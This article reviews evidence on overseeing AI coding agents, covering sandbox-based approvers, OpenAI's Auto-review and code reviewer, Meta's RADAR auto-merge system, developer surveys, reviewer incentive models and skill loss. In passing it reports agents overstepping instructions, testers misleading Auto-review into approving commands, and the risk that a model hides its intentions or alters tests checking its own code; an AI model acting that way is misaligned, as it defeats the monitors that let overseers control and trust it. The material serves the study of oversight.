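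The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, and paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command. They then tested several approvers with the same agent. Their system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it changed and what it tried to reach, and gives this record to a language model that decides whether to keep the result or undo it.

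| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with a substitute model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent harm only by blocking most of the safe commands too. The auto mode row is weak evidence about Anthropic's own classifier, because the researchers had to use another company's model in its place. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and a program may behave differently the next time it runs. Still, the experiment shows that better evidence can matter more than a stricter approver. The same might be true of human reviewers, whose approval prompts usually show only the command.

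*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the nearest outside test of human approval. Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. However, the tasks were much easier to judge, because each prompt described its action in plain language and more than a third of the prompts concerned overreach. People may also have welcomed some of the overreach they allowed, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them approved.

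A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9%. Removing eight harmless prompts saved some effort but didn't make people noticeably stricter about the rest, although sessions lasted only about two minutes, which gave people little time to get tired.

Yan also tested standing rules. Before the day began, a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the other one.

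### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. A second agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Unlike Anthropic's classifier as described in March, the reviewer can see the results of the agent's earlier actions and look up missing information.

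Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed automatically and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

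With manual approval, users would have received 720 prompts. With Auto-review they received three, or 240 times fewer.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests users would approve, but not that the approvals were right, since some users may have clicked without reading.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on mostly artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say it allowed the rest mostly because they weren't serious enough. On a harder benchmark of whole agent runs, it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of runs.

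If all seven denials were correct, and the reviewer also caught 90.3% of dangerous requests in practice, it would miss roughly 0.75 dangerous ones in every 10,000 actions, or 75 in a million. A company that runs many agents could reach a million actions quickly.

The estimate leaves out any harmful actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check and where 93% of the actions took place. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its request look harmless. They recommend other monitoring for this case, including of the model's written reasoning.

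### Plans, commands and production changes

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that users know whether a plan solves the right problem but may not know what a long command will delete. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

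Developers' own accounts support this. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. Respondents also gave agents less freedom in planning than in any other activity.

But the two rejection rates may differ because plans need changing more often, so they can't show that people review plans better. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsatisfactory, a perfect reviewer would reject them at these same rates. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, whereas with a command they mainly have to judge whether it is safe. Plans are also rarer, and changing one takes little effort because the work hasn't started. A fair comparison would need an experiment that put known faults into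 plans, as Anthropic's experiment did with commands.

Approving a good plan doesn't make every later command safe. A plan to remove old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) may be sensible, but the agent could still delete the wrong ones. The best use of a plan may be to settle such details in advance. If the user has approved a list of branches to delete, the classifier doesn't have to infer which ones count as "old", and its most common errors come from inferring what the user consented to. None of these studies tested this use of plans.

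Reviewers who instead check the finished work can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The checks they did run led them to believe they had done enough.

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its experiment measured routine clicking, so the recommendation is consistent with the results. But people don't always review carefully when the stakes are high. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action.

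An organisation can at least keep these reviews from getting lost among routine ones. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a team can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before using particular tools, and the rule applies even in auto mode. If the team reserves such rules for production systems, prompts will be rare, and the reviewer will have time to find out what each command would do before approving it.

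## Code review in large software firms

Firms review an agent's code before merging it into their shared codebase, separately from any approval prompts for the agent's individual actions. Traditionally a colleague of the author did this review, but language models now do some of it. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, does more than one in five code reviews on the site. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that the company's AI reviewer supported over 90% of requests to merge a change, or more than 600,000 a month.

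Those tools mostly advise authors and human reviewers. RADAR, the system Meta described in May 2026, can also merge a change that nobody has read.

### A change's path through RADAR

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind, with thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups. Besides the 51% rise in changes per developer, the lines of code in each human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer, so reviewers with the same hours would have about a third as much time for each line. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents.

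Suppose RACER, one of Meta's coding agents, deletes a function that no other code uses. RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR begins by identifying where the change came from, because that determines which checks it must pass:

| Source of the change | What has to qualify first | Share that can pass the risk score | Language model reads each change |
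|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | The program | No risk check | No |
| Program that uses a language model | The program's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | The runbook's safety record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Human developer | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% | Yes |

These settings are typical, but each part of Meta can choose its own. One group has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model to judge them.

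The runbook in the example must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. It must also have few reverts (merged changes that somebody later undid), few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. The minimum matters because a short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. A runbook would need about 3,000 changes without an incident to make an incident rate above one in a thousand unlikely. RADAR also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, at up to 2,000 for the most trusted, which limits the damage a faulty runbook can do.

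RADAR leaves open-source code to human reviewers, along with code subject to American financial-reporting law and any change that needs an additional review. It also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents and those with words such as "test" in their names. An agent that could alter tests unsupervised might weaken one of the checks on its own code.

If the deletion is still eligible, the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely it is to cause an incident. A language model then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories. Safe categories include deleting unused code, adding tests and correcting comments. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes and major structural changes. The model can accept the change only if every part falls into a safe category and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

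RADAR also runs deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same code. A human-written change must get acceptable results from Meta's automatic builds and tests before the language model evaluates it.

If a deletion by RACER passes every check, it merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review, though the author can ask for one. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer as usual.

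### What Meta's results can show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. The revert rate for changes it reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth.

These ratios do not show that machine review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. The earlier example of the Diff Risk Score, which flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 changes will cause an incident:

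| | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

The incident rate is 13.5 times lower in the unflagged group than in the flagged group, even if both receive the same review. RADAR selects more strictly than this and adds several exclusions, so selection could account for the whole fiftyfold difference. Selection could even hide a harmful effect. If human reviewers would have reduced the incident rate among RADAR's changes to a hundredth of the rate elsewhere, RADAR would have doubled the number of incidents among those changes, and their incident rate would still be a fiftieth of the rate elsewhere.

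Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, but they offer one piece of evidence that avoids this selection problem. Experts at Meta examined each incident among RADAR's changes and, as far as the paper's brief note makes clear, judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. This addresses the right question, but it relies on the firm's own staff guessing what a reviewer would have noticed.

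Meta's way of counting may also make the results look better than they are. Meta divides reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, although RADAR merged only 62% of them. If the rest never went live, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, and a fiftieth would become roughly a thirtieth.

Meta later relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.3%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but Meta may have been adjusting other rules at the same time.

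The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The researchers may have meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's. In that case, RADAR's changes took 23% as long, a reduction of 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spend waiting for review and going through it. Simple changes would probably be quicker under human review too, so selection affects these figures as well.

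### The incidents that a risk score leaves behind

In the example, 40 of the 100 harmful changes are among the 90,000 that the score does not flag. At five minutes a change, reviewing the flagged group takes 833 hours, or about 14 hours for each harmful change it contains. Reviewing the unflagged group takes 7,500 hours, or about 188 hours for each harmful change. If reviewers recognised 80% of the harmful changes they saw, they would spend about 234 hours on the unflagged group for each one they found.

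Reading the unflagged changes is therefore worthwhile only if the average incident costs more than 234 hours of a developer's work, leaving aside the other benefits of reading code. A long outage at a large firm could easily exceed that, but a bug found and fixed the same afternoon would not.

A firm can miss fewer incidents by automating less. A rule that sends only the riskiest 10% of changes to people misses 40 of the 100 harmful ones. If the score ranks changes correctly, those 40 should be concentrated closer to the threshold, so the safest half of all changes contains at most 22 of them. This is a reason to prefer Meta's limits of 5%, 20% or 50% to the 10% rule.

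### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's system, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, comments on proposed changes and leaves the decision to each change's author. It reviews every change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Its developers accepted slightly lower recall to reduce false alarms, so that people would keep reading its comments.

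Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, because some authors may have ignored correct comments about problems that seemed minor, and others may have accepted mistaken ones, particularly since they often had OpenAI's Codex make the fix.

The figure was 53% for changes that people had written and 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. The comments on Codex's code may have been worse, or authors who hadn't studied the code may have been less able to recognise a good comment about it.

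Trębacz and colleagues also tested recall directly. They took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. It consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in AI-written code, and its recall on AI-written code fell faster as they reduced the computation.

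One possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the AI code, so it may miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing. Another is that Codex had already avoided the obvious mistakes, leaving ones that were harder to find. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also overstates recall for both kinds of code, because it leaves out any problem that neither the earlier reviewer nor the people checking it had noticed.

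Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's changes, because authors still act on a similar share of the problems it raises. That is weaker evidence than the recall test, since authors can act only on faults the reviewer reports. OpenAI has replaced the models in both comparisons, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could begin to rely too much on the automated reviewer and treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote, so the warning applies mostly to the other 64%. They also report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer catches real faults, but they don't give a number.

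### Faster reviews and longer queues

An AI reviewer can speed up each human review without shortening the queue of code awaiting review. Newman and colleagues found signs of this at a large multinational company, evidently Microsoft, where the researchers worked. They interviewed 24 developers, most with unusually heavy reviewing loads, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, some incomplete.

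Of developers asked how AI had affected their reviewing, 78% said it had improved quality and 4% said it had made quality worse. For speed, the figures were 68% and 11%. Yet 56% of developers found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

The tools probably didn't cause that extra difficulty. Interviewees described turning to AI because they were already overwhelmed, and one built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Growth in volume can also cancel out a real improvement. If the number of changes rises by 51%, as it did at Meta, a reviewer has to spend 34% less time on each one to keep up. A tool that cuts the time per review by 20% would still leave the reviewer spending 21% more time reviewing.

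AI comments also take time to read and check. Among developers, 53% found them too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify. At least half the time, 46% worried that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. Developers offered helpful strategies for each of the most serious problems except over-reliance.

Many of the difficulties begin with the code's author. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee said people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read code from colleagues with good records more quickly, but now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because those colleagues may not have written or even read it. This is a potential weakness in RADAR's rules for human developers, which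 depend partly on the author's role and experience.

More developers said that missing context in change descriptions had become less of a problem (47%) than said it had become more of one (20%), perhaps because AI writes descriptions that authors used to skip.

When asked which remedies had helped most, 27% of the developers who responded included having authors check their own changes before submitting them, and 26% included giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. These figures reflect opinions, not measured effects. The response rate was 9%, and people with strong views on code review may have been more likely to answer.

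### What changed at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton measured what developers did, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover code changes, meetings and progress on assigned tasks. According to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), the current version of the study covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms.

Chen and Stratton compare firms that had adopted coding agents with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison is valid if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depended partly on how long each firm took over legal approval, security checks and trials. Their argument would be weaker if some firms adopted early because they were already growing faster.

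The study counted work as finished when a team closed a task in its project-tracking software, which happens once the code is in use. If tasks had grown larger, this count could have missed a real increase in output, so the study also predicted how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

The November version of the paper, as Woodruff summarises it, reports larger effects than the August version did:

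| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Requests to merge a change | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change, and at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for finished tasks is above the highest increase given as plausible in the August version. The earlier data ended in March 2026 and the later data in August, so better agents may explain some of the difference, although the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

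The time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Woodruff had argued that most overloaded teams approve code without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder".

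Another pair of estimates suggests a more modest conclusion. Firms put 43.4% more labour into review, almost exactly matching the increase in the number of lines. If the two estimates cover the same work, reviewers spent about as much effort on each line as before, and much of the extra delay came from waiting. This is still evidence against widespread careless approval. Coding labour fell by 22.7%, which suggests that the firms kept up their standard of review mainly by moving people from coding to review.

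Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff infers that reviewers were catching the additional faults and sending the code back. This is plausible, but the extra code may also have included work nobody needed, which would produce neither finished tasks nor bug reports. Woodruff also points out that bug reports don't measure outages, and that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

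Faster review could let these firms produce much more software. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, if review doesn't get faster, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%.

Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating how easily AI can substitute for human effort. Their estimate of this elasticity is 0.25, where zero would mean that AI and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. In a standard economic formula with equal weight on AI effort A and human effort H, both starting at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

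output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort could not raise it by more than 26%. These figures use equal weights only as an illustration, and the elasticity reflects the tools firms had when the researchers collected their data. If AI can take over the review, it will become a better substitute for human effort and the limit will rise.

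### Should people still read most code?

The prospect of such gains has sharpened a dispute, outlined by Newman and colleagues, over whether people should review code. At one extreme, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and the computer scientist Martin Monperrus announced the end of code review in a 2026 paper. At the other, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes software security advice, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require a person to review every change.

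Managers have practical reasons to want reviewers to read less. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that since January 2026 directors have been calling review the new bottleneck. Woodruff agrees that review is a bottleneck but wants firms to protect it, because the delay comes partly from reviewers doing their job. A firm can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by letting a model approve more of them. A manager's dashboard shows the same shorter times either way, and the difference may not become apparent for months.

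DX's *what are code reviews even for* argues that firms have brought much of the load on themselves by neglecting old advice, such as keeping changes small and running automated checks before asking a person to look. Newman and colleagues' survey supports this. In it, 47% of developers had trouble with overly large changes at least half the time, but only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks them. Smaller changes won't remove the load if agents submit more of them, though each one should be easier to judge.

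Much of the disagreement depends on how many faults people would find after a good automated review, which none of these firms' data shows. Meta compared different kinds of changes, OpenAI counted comments that authors acted on, and Chen and Stratton measured delays and comments without knowing which faults reviewers had prevented. Meta could find out by sending human reviewers a random share of the changes that RADAR approves and counting the serious faults they find.

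Reading changes might help reviewers learn the code even if they find no problems. Most reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data already knew the code they reviewed. If they gained that knowledge partly by reading earlier changes, a firm whose developers stop reading changes will gradually lose the reviewers it needs for difficult ones. One developer in Newman and colleagues' interviews called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

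People may already be learning less from the reviews they still do. In the survey, 62% said review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it had become less valuable for understanding the codebase. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little knowledge through RADAR so far, because the changes it handles differ from those that people typically review. A reviewer learns much less from the deletion of an unused function than from a new design. But Adams and colleagues expect that the loss could grow as automation expands.

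The evidence therefore supports having people read fewer changes, chosen by risk, more strongly than it supports having them read all changes or none. Meta's results make it reasonable to stop reading routine deletions and reformatting, but they provide very little evidence about the changes that RADAR sends to people. A firm that stopped reading those as well would rely on an evaluator whose recall it doesn't know.

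How far to go also depends on what happens after a mistake. Osmani contrasts a developer whose side project has a dozen users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old business system, and argues that most advice comes from one of them telling the other how to work. A similar contrast may explain why Meta and Debian chose such different rules. Meta releases changes in stages, monitors them and can quickly undo one that causes trouble on its own servers. Debian's software runs on computers that its volunteers don't control, so a faulty change that gets past review is much harder to undo.

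## How automated checks can weaken human scrutiny

An automated check crowds out human scrutiny if it makes reviewers less thorough in the checking still left to them. Suppose a hospital buys a program that finds broken ribs on chest X-rays. If radiologists then spend less time on each image and miss more lung tumours, which the program doesn't look for, patients may be worse off even though the program works well.

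Automated checks could crowd out human scrutiny in four ways. Reviewers may have less reason to look carefully, managers may reward only what machines can count, people may lose skills they no longer practise, and an organisation may keep a reviewer mainly to make a weak system look acceptable. Crowding out is more likely if reviewers don't spend the time they save on harder cases, or if they miss more problems in areas the checks don't cover. A fall in reviewing hours is weaker evidence, because the checks may have replaced work that people did no better.

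### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer has checked an item. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes a bigger problem as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their reasoning, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, when errors are rare, reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply.

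In a simplified model, careful review of an item takes time and effort worth c to the reviewer and has a chance p of finding an error. A reviewer who cares only about money will review carefully only if the reward for finding an error is at least c/p. If c is $1, the minimum reward rises from $10 to $1,000 as p falls from 10% to 0.1%.

The firm would pay the $1,000 only once in a thousand items, which is still $1 an item on average. The expense grows if the firm rewards correct output instead of catches. A reviewer who approves everything unread is then right 99.9% of the time, and careful review raises the chance of earning the reward by only 0.1 percentage points. To make that worth $1 of effort, the firm has to offer $1,000 for every correct item:

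| Chance of finding an error | Minimum reward | Average pay per item if the firm rewards catches | Average pay per item if it rewards correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of paying for correct output. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for an accurate batch, don't remove the problem. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their lower bound on pay under such rules grows with the logarithm of 1/p. This bound triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

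Paying reviewers for each error they catch also means that the firm has to confirm every reported error, because a reviewer who stands to earn $1,000 has a reason to dispute sound items. A reviewer who checks 100 items a day would wait ten working days on average for a payment, and few people would accept such an irregular income unless they were paid more.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for catching seeded errors, which are known faults that the firm places among the real items. If 2% of items contain one, a $50 bonus for each correction makes careful review worth an average of $1 per item, however rare real errors become. The method fails if reviewers can recognise seeded errors without checking the item, so one suggestion is to reuse the AI's own past mistakes. The experiments used simulated workers whose effort follows the model's own formula, so real reviewers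 may respond differently.

The paradox matters only when errors are expensive. If careful review takes $1 of effort per item and the error rate is 0.1%, finding one error takes $1,000 of effort, so a firm whose errors cost $200 each is right to stop looking. If each error costs $20,000, careful review saves an average of $20 per item. But a firm that pays for correct output would still have to spend $1,000 per item to get it. According to Wharton, firms in this position may delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

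It can make sense to choose the less reliable system. Suppose the firm keeps its reward for a catch at $10, so careful review is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong at least 10% of the time. If the AI is wrong 11% of the time, a reviewer who never misses an error will correct all its mistakes. If the AI improves to a 9% error rate, the reviewer stops checking and 9% of the final output is wrong. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a model with the same sudden drop in effort once the AI's reliability passes a threshold. People respond to the reliability they perceive, so a reviewer who overestimates an AI will stop checking too soon. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this response to perceived reliability.

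Firms can also look for AI whose failures are predictable. If an AI is wrong on 1% of items and nobody can tell which, the reward for catching an error has to be $100. If reviewers know beforehand that all the errors fall within a particular tenth of the items, the error rate there is 10% and a $10 reward is enough.

These models assume that workers know the error rate and care only about pay. They have some experimental support. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. But better incentives may not be enough. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people who could double their hourly pay by being accurate still followed the AI's wrong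 verdicts.

The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied put more labour into review after adopting coding agents, not less. This is consistent with Bastani and Cachon's argument, which applies when faults become rare, because the agents' code still had enough faults to make careful reading worthwhile. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts came closer to having rare faults, but its testers did badly even early in a session, before they could have learned how rare dangerous commands were.

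### Rewarding what machines can count

Pay can also influence which faults people look for. In a 1991 paper on multitask principal–agent analysis, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer could measure. A reviewer might divide the day between clearing an automated evaluator's flags, which software can count, and checking whether each item does what its author intended, which is much harder to measure.

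Let t₁ be the hours spent on flags and t₂ the hours spent on intent. In a simple version of the model, both tasks are equally tiring and the firm pays a bonus of w for each hour's worth of cleared flags. The reviewer's payoff, apart from salary, is

w × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the total hours worked. Moving an hour from intent to flags leaves the total unchanged and earns another w. The reviewer therefore gains by moving every hour to flags, however small the bonus.

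Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed salary. Suppose the reviewer will work six hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the firm asks for three hours on flags and three on intent. If neither check is any use without the other, so that the value to the firm is t₁ × t₂, that value is 9. If a bonus persuades the reviewer to work seven hours, all on flags, the value is zero. With less extreme assumptions, the bonus would reduce the time spent on intent without eliminating it. An employer may therefore do better not to offer a bonus for a measurable task when another important task can't be measured.

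Automated checks make more of a reviewer's work countable, including flags cleared, comments resolved and minutes per item. They can also make a good result a poorer guide to whether someone worked carefully. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model an AI that makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. The firm can observe the result but not the effort. To get careful work, it has to offer

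pay for a good result ≥ (cost of careful work − cost of passable work) / chance that passable work fails

Suppose a day of careful work costs the worker the equivalent of $100 in effort, while passable work costs $60 and fails one time in five. The firm has to pay at least $40 / 0.2, or $200. If AI lowers the two costs to $90 and $30, the minimum rises to $300, although the work has become easier. The firm can instead settle for passable work and pay just enough to keep the worker, which is the cost of the effort plus, say, $20. With a good result worth $900 to the firm, the daily figures are:

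| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for careful work | $200 | $300 |
| Profit from careful work | $700 | $600 |
| Pay for passable work | $80 | $50 |
| Profit from passable work | $640 | $670 |

The firm chooses careful work before AI and passable work afterwards. Its profit falls from $700 to $670, and the worker's gain after subtracting effort falls from $100 to $20. Both would be better off without the AI, but Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt it on their own may do so anyway. The researchers expect firms to move away from jobs that involve judgement, verification and responsibility for quality.

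Neither paper measured what reviewers pay attention to, so this explanation rests mostly on theory. Holmström and Milgrom's model also suggests how automation could help. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. If an automated evaluator took over all the easily measured checks, reviewers would have only the hard-to-measure ones left, and no bonus for easily measured work would draw them away. But the problem will return if a manager then rewards reviewers for the number of items they approve each day.

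### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland had performed without AI, 795 in the three months before their centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

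The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so detection may have changed because the patients differed between the two periods, because of the season, or for some other reason. The association remained clear after the researchers adjusted for other factors, with the odds of finding an adenoma 0.69 times as high after AI exposure as before, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The result also doesn't show whether the doctors lost ability or paid less attention. Doctors who are used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on a day without them.

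A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
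|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish estimate has a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89, and the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

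Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on AI, because it never helped them find more polyps. Among the less experienced doctors, more than a year of additional practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, but practice could have affected that result too.

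Better AI could make skills harder to maintain, because it gives people fewer failures to learn from. In a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn when they deal with the AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay actively involved in at least this share of cases:

minimum share = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast they forget. Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, people must stay involved in half of all cases. If it fails on 1%, they must stay involved in 91%, which leaves little for the AI to take over.

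The size of this effect depends on how much people also learn from checking correct outputs. *The Institutional Window* notes that the minimum share still rises as AI improves, unless checking a correct output teaches as much as dealing with a failure. But if it teaches half as much, the minimum share in the example rises only from 15% to 17%. The evidence from colonoscopy doesn't show how much doctors learn this way.

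Using AI may be worthwhile even if it does reduce doctors' skill. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors' detection rate rose by those 14.4 percentage points with AI and, as in the Polish study, fell by 6 points without it, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in at least 30% of examinations. This calculation combines very different groups of patients, and the Norwegian trial found no gain for experienced doctors, so the true threshold could be much higher.

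If a hospital needs its doctors to manage without AI, for example during a computer failure, it can periodically remove their access, as Prasanna Tambe suggests in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. This would also let the hospital measure whether their unaided performance is declining.

### Reviewers who make a weak system look acceptable

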